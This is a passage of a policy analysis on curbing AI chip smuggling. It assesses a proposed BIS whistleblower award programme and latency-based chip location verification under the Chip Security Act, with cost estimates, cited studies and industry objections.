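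To keep $11 million a year after paying awards, BIS would have to collect about $16 million from cases that began with tips if awards were 30%, or $12 million if they were 10%. IAPS put the median annual total of BIS-related civil and criminal penalties since fiscal 2011 at $29 million. With 30% awards, more than half of all penalties in a typical year would therefore have to come from whistleblower cases, unless the programme increased the total.

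The fund would be hardest to finance in its first years. IAPS expected existing penalties to get the programme going within one or two years, and Grunewald made a similar argument. But under the text that the U.S. Senate passed, the fund receives only fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information or began because of it, so the ordinary penalties that BIS already collects wouldn't count. If the first whistleblower cases take four years, BIS would have to take about $44 million from its regular budget in the meantime. The Act allows this, but the money would come from other enforcement.

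The fund could soon be empty again even after the first fines arrive. If BIS collected $40 million in the fifth year, paid $12 million in awards and spent $11 million running the programme, it would have to spend the remaining $17 million on enforcement that year or send it to the Treasury. If it then collected nothing in the sixth year, the fund would have no money for that year's $11 million in costs. The Act's provision for using BIS's regular budget applies only until the fund receives its first deposit.

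Kean's amendment would let the fund keep the $17 million, enough to cover another year and a half. A very large fine would help much less under the Senate's rules. The $560 million left in the supporters' example is more than four times BIS's enforcement budget for 2026, so BIS probably couldn't spend it sensibly within a year, and most of it would go to the Treasury.

It is less clear whether criminal fines would go into the fund. IAPS pointed out that the fund might receive only BIS's civil penalties, not fines won by Justice Department prosecutors. The Senate's text still limits deposits to fines "collected by the Secretary", though it also changes the law on criminal fines so that some could be deposited. If BIS owed awards on criminal fines but couldn't deposit those fines, the awards could drain the fund.

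### The programme it copies

The bill is modelled on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

One of the SEC's largest whistleblower cases involved Merrill Lynch, a brokerage that had used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. After insiders reported this, Merrill settled for $415 million in 2016. Two years later, the SEC paid three whistleblowers a total of $83 million, or 20% of the settlement, according to Grunewald.

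The SEC's programme started slowly. It began accepting claims under its new rules in August 2011 and paid its first award, of about $50,000, a year later. According to the SEC's annual reports on the programme, it had received about 14,000 tips by September 2015 but had paid a total of $54 million to only 22 people. Cases take years, so the early awards understate how many of those tips were useful. In fiscal 2023 the SEC paid nearly $600 million to 68 people, including a single award of $279 million. In fiscal 2024 it paid $255 million to 47 people.

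Grunewald put total awards at more than $2.2 billion by June 2025, of which the first four years accounted for $54 million, or about 2.5%. If BIS's programme grew at the same pace, Congress might judge it a failure long before it had been fairly tested.

The number of tips to the SEC has also risen, from about 3,000 in fiscal 2012 to nearly 25,000 in fiscal 2024, although two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. The SEC had the staff to handle far more tips than BIS could. It had nearly 5,000 employees in 2024, about eight times the number of posts at BIS, though most of them did not handle tips.

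The SEC's fund is also less likely than the one in the Senate's bill to run out of money for awards after a bad year for whistleblower cases. When its balance is below $300 million, the SEC can add penalties from cases that didn't involve whistleblowers, as long as the money isn't due to victims. The SEC also doesn't have to hand over the fund's surplus every year, and it pays its enforcement staff from its regular budget.

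### How much the SEC programme has brought in

Grunewald estimated that whistleblowers had helped the SEC impose between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. IAPS gave a figure of over $6 billion. The range comes from dividing the $2.2 billion in awards by the highest and lowest percentages the SEC can pay:

$2.2 billion ÷ 0.30 = $7.3 billion

$2.2 billion ÷ 0.10 = $22 billion

The true figure is probably close to the bottom of this range. The SEC's rules favour the full 30% for most awards of up to $5 million, and the figure would be $22 billion only if the SEC had paid the minimum in every case. If the Merrill Lynch award of 20% were typical, the figure would be $11 billion.

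The $6 billion figure can't cover the same cases, though, because $2.2 billion would be 37% of it, which is above the legal maximum. One reason is probably that the two figures cover different periods. Another is that the SEC also pays awards on money that other agencies collect in related cases, which an estimate based on awards would include but a count of the SEC's own penalties would not.

These figures don't measure how much extra money the programme brought in, because the SEC might have discovered some of the violations anyway, perhaps later or with weaker evidence. If it would have collected half of the $7.3 billion without whistleblowers, the programme added about $3.7 billion in penalties and paid $2.2 billion in awards, a net gain of $1.5 billion. If it would have collected 80% anyway, the programme added about $1.5 billion in penalties, $0.7 billion less than it paid in awards.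 Neither calculation counts any fraud the programme deterred.

### Whether awards reduce wrongdoing

Deterrence matters more than revenue here, and there is some fairly good evidence for it in finance and health care. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee's *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) uses the fact that Dodd-Frank changed less for some companies than for others. Several states already let people sue over fraud against the state for a share of the proceeds, so companies in which those states' pension funds held shares were exposed to paid whistleblowers before 2010.

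Berger and Lee compared how fraud changed in the two groups after the law passed. They estimated that the law reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud in the newly exposed companies by 12% to 22% relative to the others. The comparison controls for anything that affected both groups equally, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. But researchers can observe only fraud that someone discovered. If awards led people to expose a larger share of fraud, the study would understate how much fraud the law deterred.

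Jetson Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023) studies lawsuits over fraud against Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue a company that has cheated the government and keep part of the money recovered. For several successful suits, the paper compares Medicare's spending on the type of care involved with a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of other types of care that had followed the same trend before the suit. Settlements worth $1.9 billion led to nearly $19 billion in savings.

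That ratio shouldn't be applied to an average tip. Leder-Luis examined large suits that succeeded, and a tip that led nowhere would have saved Medicare nothing. Still, most of the benefit came from changes in what hospitals and doctors did after the suits, which an analysis of settlements alone would miss.

Weaker evidence suggests that awards lead insiders to report fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where False Claims Act awards were often available, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud might also be easier for employees to notice, so awards may explain only part of the difference.

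If awards cut chip smuggling by 12% to 22%, as Berger and Lee found for accounting fraud, they would have stopped about 34,000 to 62,000 of the 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. At $11 million a year, that would cost about $180 to $330 per chip. The effect on smuggling may be smaller, though, because Berger and Lee studied publicly traded companies with money to pay fines. If only a quarter of smuggled chips pass through similar companies, and awards have no effect on the rest, a 12% reduction in smuggling through those companies would stop 8,400 chips, at about $1,300 each.

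### Smuggling abroad

Much of the diversion happens in Southeast Asia, so the programme needs tips from people there. According to IAPS, the SEC has received tips from more than 130 countries, which suggests that foreign workers will report to an American agency if they hear about it and can be paid.

IAPS notes that the February 2025 arrests of three men in Singapore, over servers worth $390 million, began with an anonymous tip. Singapore's authorities charged the men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where the servers would end up. So someone with useful information was willing to come forward without the promise of an American award.

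Under the Senate's bill, a tip like that would earn an award only if the person also gave it to BIS and BIS collected a fine. The maximum fine would be $780 million, which would bring an award of $78 million to $234 million. But the Singaporean authorities brought the case under their own law, and any fine they collected wouldn't count. A worker in Singapore who mainly wanted to stop the shipment would do better to call the local police, who can arrest people and search warehouses. Reporting an American supplier, if it had also broken the rules, would be a better way to earn an award.

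This makes awards less effective against small foreign resellers, but some of the biggest cases involve large companies. Employees at Supermicro or TSMC could report violations by companies with plenty of money and a lot to lose in the United States. IAPS calculated that a $1 billion fine in the TSMC case could have led to a $300 million award.

Protection from retaliation may also not cover workers abroad. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the equivalent securities law didn't protect a compliance officer at Siemens's Chinese subsidiary, because Congress hadn't written it to apply abroad. The Senate's text lets foreign citizens claim awards but doesn't explicitly extend its employment protections to workers in other countries. A technician in Malaysia who was fired for reporting a violation might therefore have no case in an American court.

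### Existing award programmes

BIS already encourages people to report export violations to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs an award programme for money laundering and sanctions violations. Smuggling sometimes involves one of these offences. For example, prosecutors might treat the payments from China to Janford Realtor as money laundering.

FinCEN's programme doesn't cover export violations without such a connection, though, and it pays awards only after the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. IAPS points out that a civil penalty from BIS alone doesn't count. BIS's $252.5 million penalty against Applied Materials wouldn't by itself have earned a whistleblower anything from FinCEN, but under the Senate's bill it could have led to an award of $25 million to $76 million.

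The Justice Department began its own programme as a three-year pilot in August 2024. It pays for information about corporate crime that leads to the forfeiture of more than $1 million, with awards of up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited. In May 2025, the department added sanctions offences and customs fraud to the crimes the programme covered, but it didn't give export violations a category of their own.

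This programme pays for tips that lead to forfeitures, which the Senate's bill apparently doesn't. If the government permanently kept the $50 million in goods and cash it seized in Operation Gatekeeper, and the department accepted the case as one of its covered crimes, an award could reach $15 million. But the programme can't pay for a tip that leads only to a civil fine. Whistleblowers also need to know which agency to approach, and a freight company employee in Penang, for example, probably wouldn't know the difference between customs fraud and an export violation.

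A single programme at BIS would be easier to advertise, since BIS already talks to exporters, distributors and freight companies. Congress could make it much more useful against smugglers by adding a share of forfeited goods to the awards.

### False and late tips

Large awards might encourage people to send in guesses, exaggerations or lies about a competitor. The Senate's bill requires anyone who wants an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and BIS can ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible. The Act also doesn't protect people from retaliation by their employer if they knowingly report something false.

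These rules should discourage malicious reports more than hopeful ones. A person who sends BIS a shipping record that might mean something hasn't lied, and sending it takes almost no effort. At eight hours per tip, checking 1,000 tips would take BIS about $2.1 million of staff time. If one of those tips led BIS to stop a shipment of 2,400 chips, checking all of them would cost less than $900 per chip.

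Awards may also encourage insiders to delay reporting. Grunewald calculated that an insider could have earned more than $150 million by reporting TSMC's violation when it had made only half of the chips. According to IAPS's figure, the same person could have earned $300 million by waiting until all of them were made. BIS can prevent this by paying a higher percentage for earlier reports. If it paid 30% for the early report and 10% for the late one, the awards would be $150 million and $100 million. The Senate's text allows this but doesn't require it, so BIS would need to publish its policy before insiders decided when to report.

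### Reporting inside the company

Companies worry that employees will report problems to the government before managers have a chance to fix them. Some chip companies already let employees report diversion anonymously, according to the industry's trade association. If a worker reports a mistake internally, the company can stop the next shipment within days, which BIS usually can't do.

IAPS notes that in fiscal 2021, three quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers had first tried to report internally. This suggests that awards don't eliminate internal reporting, though it doesn't show how many people would have reported internally without them. To encourage people to tell their company first, the SEC can increase the award for those who do, and they can still receive one if the company then reports itself.

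The Senate's bill requires information to be new to BIS, so an employee who reports a violation to their company could lose the award if the company discloses it first. That gives employees a reason to contact BIS immediately, which might deprive an honest company of the lower penalty for voluntary disclosure. Kean's amendment solves the problem by letting the employee still qualify as the original source. The Senate could adopt that wording at almost no cost.

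### Paying people who took part

Some of the best information will come from people who helped with the smuggling. Paying them may seem unfair, and critics also worry that people would arrange violations to report them for the award.

A group that staged a violation to collect an award would lose money if it also shared the costs. In Grunewald's example of a $10 million penalty, the whistleblower would receive $1 million to $3 million, so the group would lose at least $7 million. Using a shell company that can't pay wouldn't help, because the award is a share of what BIS collects. An employee could profit by tricking their employer into breaking the rules, but Grunewald found no examples of this in other successful programmes.

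Paying someone who took part in a violation is a harder choice. The Senate's text doesn't mention participants, but it disqualifies information obtained through a crime. That rule might well cover a smuggler's knowledge of the scheme, but a driver who didn't know what was in the boxes would probably still be eligible. BIS could follow the SEC, which refuses awards to people convicted of a crime connected to the case but can pay others who played a minor part.

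Being too strict about which participants can claim an award would make the programme much less useful. Operation Gatekeeper involved buyers, drivers, warehouse workers and people who changed labels, and any of them could have exposed it. If each person knows that the others could earn millions by reporting, the organisers have to pay them more, tell them less or involve fewer people. All of these make smuggling more expensive, even if nobody sends a tip.

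### Sources in China

A person in China who reports smuggling to the United States could lose their job and be prosecuted under China's counter-espionage law. China broadened the law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, which the authorities could interpret to include information about a military buyer's chips. The person's family might also be at risk, and a sudden payment from the US government would be difficult to explain.

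The Senate's bill requires BIS to keep confidential any information that could identify a whistleblower, and it lets whistleblowers communicate with BIS through a lawyer. But BIS may have to reveal that information to a defendant in a public case, and can share it with foreign law enforcement. A smuggler might also work out who sent a tip if only three people knew about the shipment.

BIS can reduce the danger by using the tip only as a lead. If an engineer in Shenzhen sends the serial numbers of some servers, BIS can ask the manufacturer who bought them and build its case from the sales records. The engineer's name may never need to appear in court. BIS could also delay payment until the engineer has left China. Even with these precautions, it should probably aim its advertising at people in Singapore, Malaysia and the United States, who can report with much less risk.

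### Reading the tips

BIS already has more leads than it can investigate, so more tips might only add to the backlog. IAPS replies that whistleblowers would provide better leads, with documents and context that analysts can't get from trade records. It also points to BIS's larger budget for 2026, and to the fund, which can pay for investigations.

The first reply is the strongest, because agents learned from the New Jersey tip which warehouse to visit, whereas an analyst looking through customs records would have had to identify the false labels first. The fund is less reassuring, since it would probably be empty in its first few years, when BIS would need people to read the first tips.

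The Senate's deadlines could also push BIS to work on the wrong cases. BIS would have to open a formal investigation into every credible report, even one about a minor paperwork violation, while its own analysts' leads would have no deadline. With no minimum fine, BIS could receive many reports about small violations. Congress could let BIS set aside credible but minor reports, or give the agency perhaps $10 million a year for the first four years, which would cover most of the programme's costs under the earlier assumptions.

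Another option is to let whistleblowers bring cases themselves, as they do under the False Claims Act. Grunewald notes that such suits accounted for about 90% of the $2.2 billion the government recovered under that law in 2022. Private lawyers would do some of the work that BIS lacks the staff for, and would have a reason to reject weak cases because they usually get paid only if they win. But a public lawsuit could reveal intelligence sources or warn smugglers before agents had seized the chips. A federal judge in Florida also ruled in 2024 that these suits are unconstitutional, though the government urged an appeals court to overturn the decision.

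## Rules requiring chips to report their location

Location verification could fill some of the gaps left by inspections, which cover a data centre only on the day of the visit, and by tips, which depend on someone deciding to send them. If an exported chip's location had to be verified every week or month, its manufacturer would soon notice if the chip had moved or stopped responding. Satellite positioning works poorly inside data centres, so most proposals rely on measuring how long messages take to travel over the internet.

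### Timing a signed reply

The method needs a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in it, and sends the signature back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

The landmark also measures the delay, which limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km:

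maximum distance = ½ × 10 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

As Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the delay in a chip's reply to a landmark server only lets officials rule out places too far away for the signal to have travelled in that time. For example, a quick enough reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur shows that a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia isn't in China, because the nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away. The chip could still be in Singapore or southern Thailand.

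The chip is usually much closer to the landmark than the limit calculated from its reply time, because cables take detours, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be, so landmarks should send many challenges and use the fastest reply. Some radio and laser links are faster than fibre, carrying signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious official would use a radius of 1,500 km, which still excludes China.

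*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence. The owner of a server can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. A fast reply to Kuala Lumpur therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from Shenzhen or from a Malaysian data centre with a bad connection.

Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical approach that uses past delays to estimate where the chip most likely is. This estimate is more precise than the circles, but it assumes that network conditions are normal, whereas the circles depend only on the speed of the signal.

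Precision matters most near China's borders. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need to receive a chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. This is feasible only if the chip is close to the landmark and has a good connection. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. If 500 were spread evenly over the world's land, most chips would be within about 300 km of one, but it would make more sense to put them near large data centres and in countries that border China.

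### What a reply leaves open

A chip's signed reply to a location check doesn't show who is using the chip or what for. A chip in Malaysia would send the same reply whether a local hospital or a Chinese company was renting it over the internet.

The location check also can't reliably distinguish neighbouring buildings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). If a licensed buyer in Johor sold its servers to an unlicensed company across the street, the chips' replies would look the same as before.

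A chip can't reply without power, so the method offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, according to IAPS. In Operation Gatekeeper, the smugglers relabelled the chips in American warehouses and sent them abroad before any honest customer had installed them. Location verification would have helped only if the seller had expected each chip to report by a certain date, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and had followed up when one didn't.

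Most smuggled chips would probably stop replying to location checks, since their new owners can keep them off the internet. In the Malaysian case, 2,400 chips sat in a data centre for some weeks before going to China. With monthly checks, Nvidia would have learned within about a month that they had stopped responding, and would have known their last location and their buyer. As with an audit, this would have been too late to stop the shipment, but early enough for Nvidia to refuse the buyer's next order.

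### Tests on existing chips

Existing chips can do most of this. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne concluded in IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* that timing a chip's replies was the most promising approach. Engineers have since built a prototype, which IAPS calls "rudimentary", for the H100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the method's median accuracy at about 60 miles and says this is enough for almost perfect country-level accuracy. That seems right for Kuala Lumpur, but half of the estimates would be off by more than 60 miles, so some for chips in Hanoi would land on the wrong side of the border.

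The experiments in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* used rented chips, including some without the security features needed to sign a challenge. The researchers identified each chip by small physical differences in its hardware and then timed its replies. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores a similar idea. Such fingerprints could help with older chips, but someone has to record a chip's fingerprint before it goes missing.

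| Source | Accuracy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, via Voltgrid News | about 32 km | Best case |
| *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* | 79 km | B200 chip with many landmarks nearby |
| Foundation for American Innovation | about 97 km | Median |
| *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* | 298 km | V100 chip far from the nearest landmark |

The figures measure slightly different things, but the distance to the nearest landmark seems to matter more than the chip. The tests show only that the method works when the owner cooperates. They didn't measure how often a million chips in ordinary use would fail to reply for innocent reasons, and that failure rate will largely determine how much work the system creates.

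### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The software worked by timing messages to servers run by Nvidia. Installing it was optional for customers.

Nvidia now offers a free monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. Data centre staff install a small program on each server, which sends Nvidia data on temperature, power use and faults. On newer chips, the tool also runs a daily check, signed by the chip, that the hardware is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware (its built-in control software). Nvidia's technical introduction to the tool is almost entirely about running data centres efficiently, and gives no accuracy figure for location. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging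 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

The signed checks work only on Nvidia's two latest families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool can monitor H100s and H200s but doesn't run signed checks on them, and it doesn't support A100s. Most of the smuggling cases described so far involve those three models. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could extend the checks to at least some of these chips.

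On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), which is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse (Voltgrid News).

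A requirement like this would have applied to Megaspeed, but not to Janford Realtor or Hao Global, which bought chips to resell. A voluntary policy also depends on Nvidia being willing to cut off paying customers, and it doesn't bind other chipmakers.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location verification. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, both versions relied on the chips themselves to verify location, with options such as regular check-ins with a server.

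The House bill became more flexible after that. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July 2025, would give the Commerce Secretary a year, rather than the original 180 days, to require location verification. The requirement would apply to the advanced chips and computers that BIS already controls. The Secretary could limit it to products sold for AI data centres, which would exempt gaming cards.

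A company could meet the requirement in several ways:

- It could use software or firmware that replies to a landmark.
- Somebody could periodically audit the site or count the chips there.
- An American company that operates the chips itself, or through a subsidiary, could certify that they are all accounted for.
- BIS could accept any other method that establishes the location with "significant confidence".

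The three main options were still in the bill in November 2026, though the last approved list may differ in detail, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The choice of method makes the law easier to comply with. A military contractor or bank that keeps its servers off the internet could use audits, and Microsoft could certify its own data centres. But smugglers would choose whichever method was easiest to cheat. BIS could prevent this by requiring new or small buyers to use signed replies and letting only established operators choose.

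The draft would also require anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips to tell BIS "promptly" if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. This leaves a gap, because a chip that stops responding provides no information about its location. A company could argue that it had nothing credible to report even if all 2,400 chips in a data centre stopped responding in one night. BIS could close the gap by requiring exporters to report long, unexplained silences.

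The requirement applies before a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it wouldn't cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that an update could add location verification to these chips. That is probably true for chips with honest owners, but buyers who already have smuggled chips would not install the update.

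### Whether the defence bill contains it

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release by Bill Huizenga's office. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

By July, leading senators had agreed to include it in their version, together with two other bills, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add all three to the final bill for fiscal 2027, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell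 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The House text, US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld reported three chip-related measures in it. These are almost certainly the ones Scott approved, so the final bill very probably contains the Chip Security Act, and the whistleblower awards are probably not one of the three.

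At that point, both chambers still had to pass the bill and President Trump had to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 and keeps the one-year deadline, BIS would have to impose the requirement by December 2027.

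### What tracking would cost

The only official estimate covers the government's share of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts federal spending at $1 million in 2026 and a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. Spending after 2026 would therefore average about $2.2 million a year, enough for about five BIS staff at $470,000 each.

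Five people could write the rules and keep records, but they couldn't investigate much. Suppose a million chips are spread over 10,000 sites, and 5% of the sites raise an unexplained alert each year. If each of the 500 alerts takes 16 hours to resolve, BIS would need 4.4 staff at a cost of about $2.1 million, nearly the whole budget. Any alert that turned out to be diversion would then need an investigation, which would cost roughly $90,000 on average and compete with other leads for the same agents.

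BIS could require chipmakers to investigate the alerts first. Nvidia, for example, could phone the customer, ask for a video of the servers, and refer only the cases it couldn't resolve to BIS. This would save public money, but it would create the same conflict of interest as letting manufacturers audit their own customers.

Nobody seems to have published a full estimate of the private costs. The engineering should be fairly cheap, because the chips can already communicate and sign messages. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that the update wouldn't take Nvidia much work. The following table gives rough annual costs for a million chips at 10,000 sites. The inputs are guesses, except for the number of landmarks and the BIS budget.

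| Cost | Who pays | Assumption | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Chipmakers | 20 engineers at $500,000 each, then 5 | $10m | $2.5m |
| Landmark servers | Chipmakers | 500 at $10,000 a year each | $5m | $5m |
| Installation and record-keeping | Buyers | 10 hours per site at $100 an hour | $10m | $10m |
| Rules and alerts | BIS | Congressional Budget Office estimate | $2.2m | $2.2m |
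| Total | | | $27m | $20m |

Requiring chips to report their location would cost a total of $27 per chip in the first year and $20 in later years, less than 0.1% of the price of a $33,000 chip. The public would pay about a tenth of this. If the engineering took five times as many people, the first-year cost would rise to $67 per chip.

Costs would rise slowly as the number of chips increased. If each site had ten times as many chips, the engineering, the landmarks and the buyers' paperwork would cost about the same, so the cost per chip would fall to about $2. If there were ten times as many sites instead, the buyers' costs would rise to $100 million and BIS would have ten times as many alerts.

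Lost sales could easily exceed everything in the table. If the requirement led foreign buyers to cancel 0.1% of a million orders, chipmakers would lose $33 million in revenue. Their actual loss would be smaller, since they would save the cost of making those chips or, while demand exceeds supply, could probably sell them to someone else. Lost sales to smugglers shouldn't count as a cost, since preventing those sales is the purpose of the rule.

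### New security hardware

Location-checking software on existing chips relies on security features built for other purposes, such as protecting customers' data in the cloud. Chipmakers could instead design hardware to verify location, resist tampering or limit what the chip can do without a valid licence. Smugglers would find this harder to defeat, but it would cost more and take years.

The cost of the hardware is difficult to predict because it depends on what the hardware has to do. If the hardware added 0.5% to the price of a $33,000 chip, it would cost $165 per chip, or $165 million for a million chips. That is more than eight times the annual cost of the software system, before design and testing. A hardware fault discovered after production could also be impossible to fix, whereas software can be updated.

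Hardware mechanisms can't help locate chips that already exist. Under the July 2025 draft, the Secretary would have a year to study better mechanisms and another two years to require any that looked suitable. If the defence bill keeps this timetable and becomes law in December 2026, new requirements might not apply until the end of 2029. Chips exported before then would rely on software alone to report their location.

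Under the draft, the Secretary must examine how much each mechanism would cost, how it would affect performance and how much it would cost to defeat. But the draft states that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a hardware-based location check or a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely. The draft is much milder than an early plan by Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips. In 2025 he wanted BIS to write rules that would prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

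Leaving out kill switches makes the law less effective, since a smuggled chip would keep working. It also removes the risk of a mistake or a hacker shutting down a hospital's servers. That seems like a sensible tradeoff for a first requirement on a million chips.

### Trading verification for exports

BIS could also make location verification voluntary and let buyers who accept it buy more chips. Under a conditional export licence, the limits on a sale depend on how well the seller can show where the chips are.

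In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a detailed proposal for changing a January 2025 rule. The rule would have let companies in many countries each import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga proposed lowering the limit to 200 in places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Malaysia and Singapore, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips that BIS had certified as secure. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it could apply the same idea to the licences it began requiring for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026.

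Chipmakers would apply for a certificate for each model and would have to prove its security worked, perhaps by paying outside experts to attack it. Burga would accept location checks 60 days after the rule came out. Features that reduce a chip's performance if it goes to the wrong place would follow after ten months. He says the scheme needs no additional government spending, which is a bit optimistic because BIS staff would still have to judge the applications, and he describes the agency as chronically understaffed.

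The lower limit would make smuggling more awkward but only slightly more expensive. To buy 10,000 uncertified chips, a smuggler would need 50 shell companies instead of six. If each cost $5,000 to set up, the total would be $250,000, or $25 per chip, compared with a gross profit of about $10,000 per chip at a 30% margin. The main benefit would be that a careful distributor might notice that many of the companies shared an address.

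But honest buyers could gain a lot from faster approval. Suppose a company has borrowed $33 million at 8% interest to buy 1,000 chips. If location verification shortened the wait for a licence by three months, the company would save $660,000, or $660 per chip, which is more than 30 times the annual cost in the table. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approved.

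The best argument for location verification as a commercial policy is that without it, BIS may have to restrict sales to a whole country because it can't tell honest buyers from smugglers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Burga says that verification lets you "have your cake and eat it too". The July 2025 draft also supports this use, since the Secretary would recommend which countries could receive more chips if the chips had security mechanisms.

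The risk is that BIS relaxes its rules too far. If it allowed 100,000 more chips into a country because they reported their location, and smugglers diverted 5% of them, 5,000 more chips would reach China. To offset this, location reporting would have to prevent the diversion of 5,000 chips that would have entered the country anyway. Burga would not use conditional licences for China or Russia, where the government could help the owner defeat the security.

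### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026). But Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

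Location reporting is hard to dismiss as infeasible now that Nvidia has decided to require its own tool abroad, but it can fairly be called untested on a large scale. Nobody has published the tool's false alarm rate across the 100,000 GPUs it covers, or the results of an independent attempt to deceive it. Nvidia could publish the false alarm rate now, which would be more useful to Congress than another demonstration on a few chips.

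Security is a more serious concern. Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the Act explicitly forbids these things. That overstates the draft bill, which says only that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require them. A future Secretary might still try to require them under another law.

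In a location check, the chip signs a random number, and its reply shows only that the chip is somewhere within a large circle around the landmark. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how heavily customers use their chips and when the chips break down. Nvidia has published the source code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so outsiders can see what it collects, and says the program can't change their settings. Even so, a foreign bank or ministry might reasonably accept the location check and refuse the rest. BIS could require only the signed reply and let chipmakers offer everything else as an option.

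Foreign governments may not trust a location-reporting system. China's main internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia over concerns about verification features (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China would probably object to any rule that made smuggling harder, so its reaction isn't a good guide to how other customers will respond.

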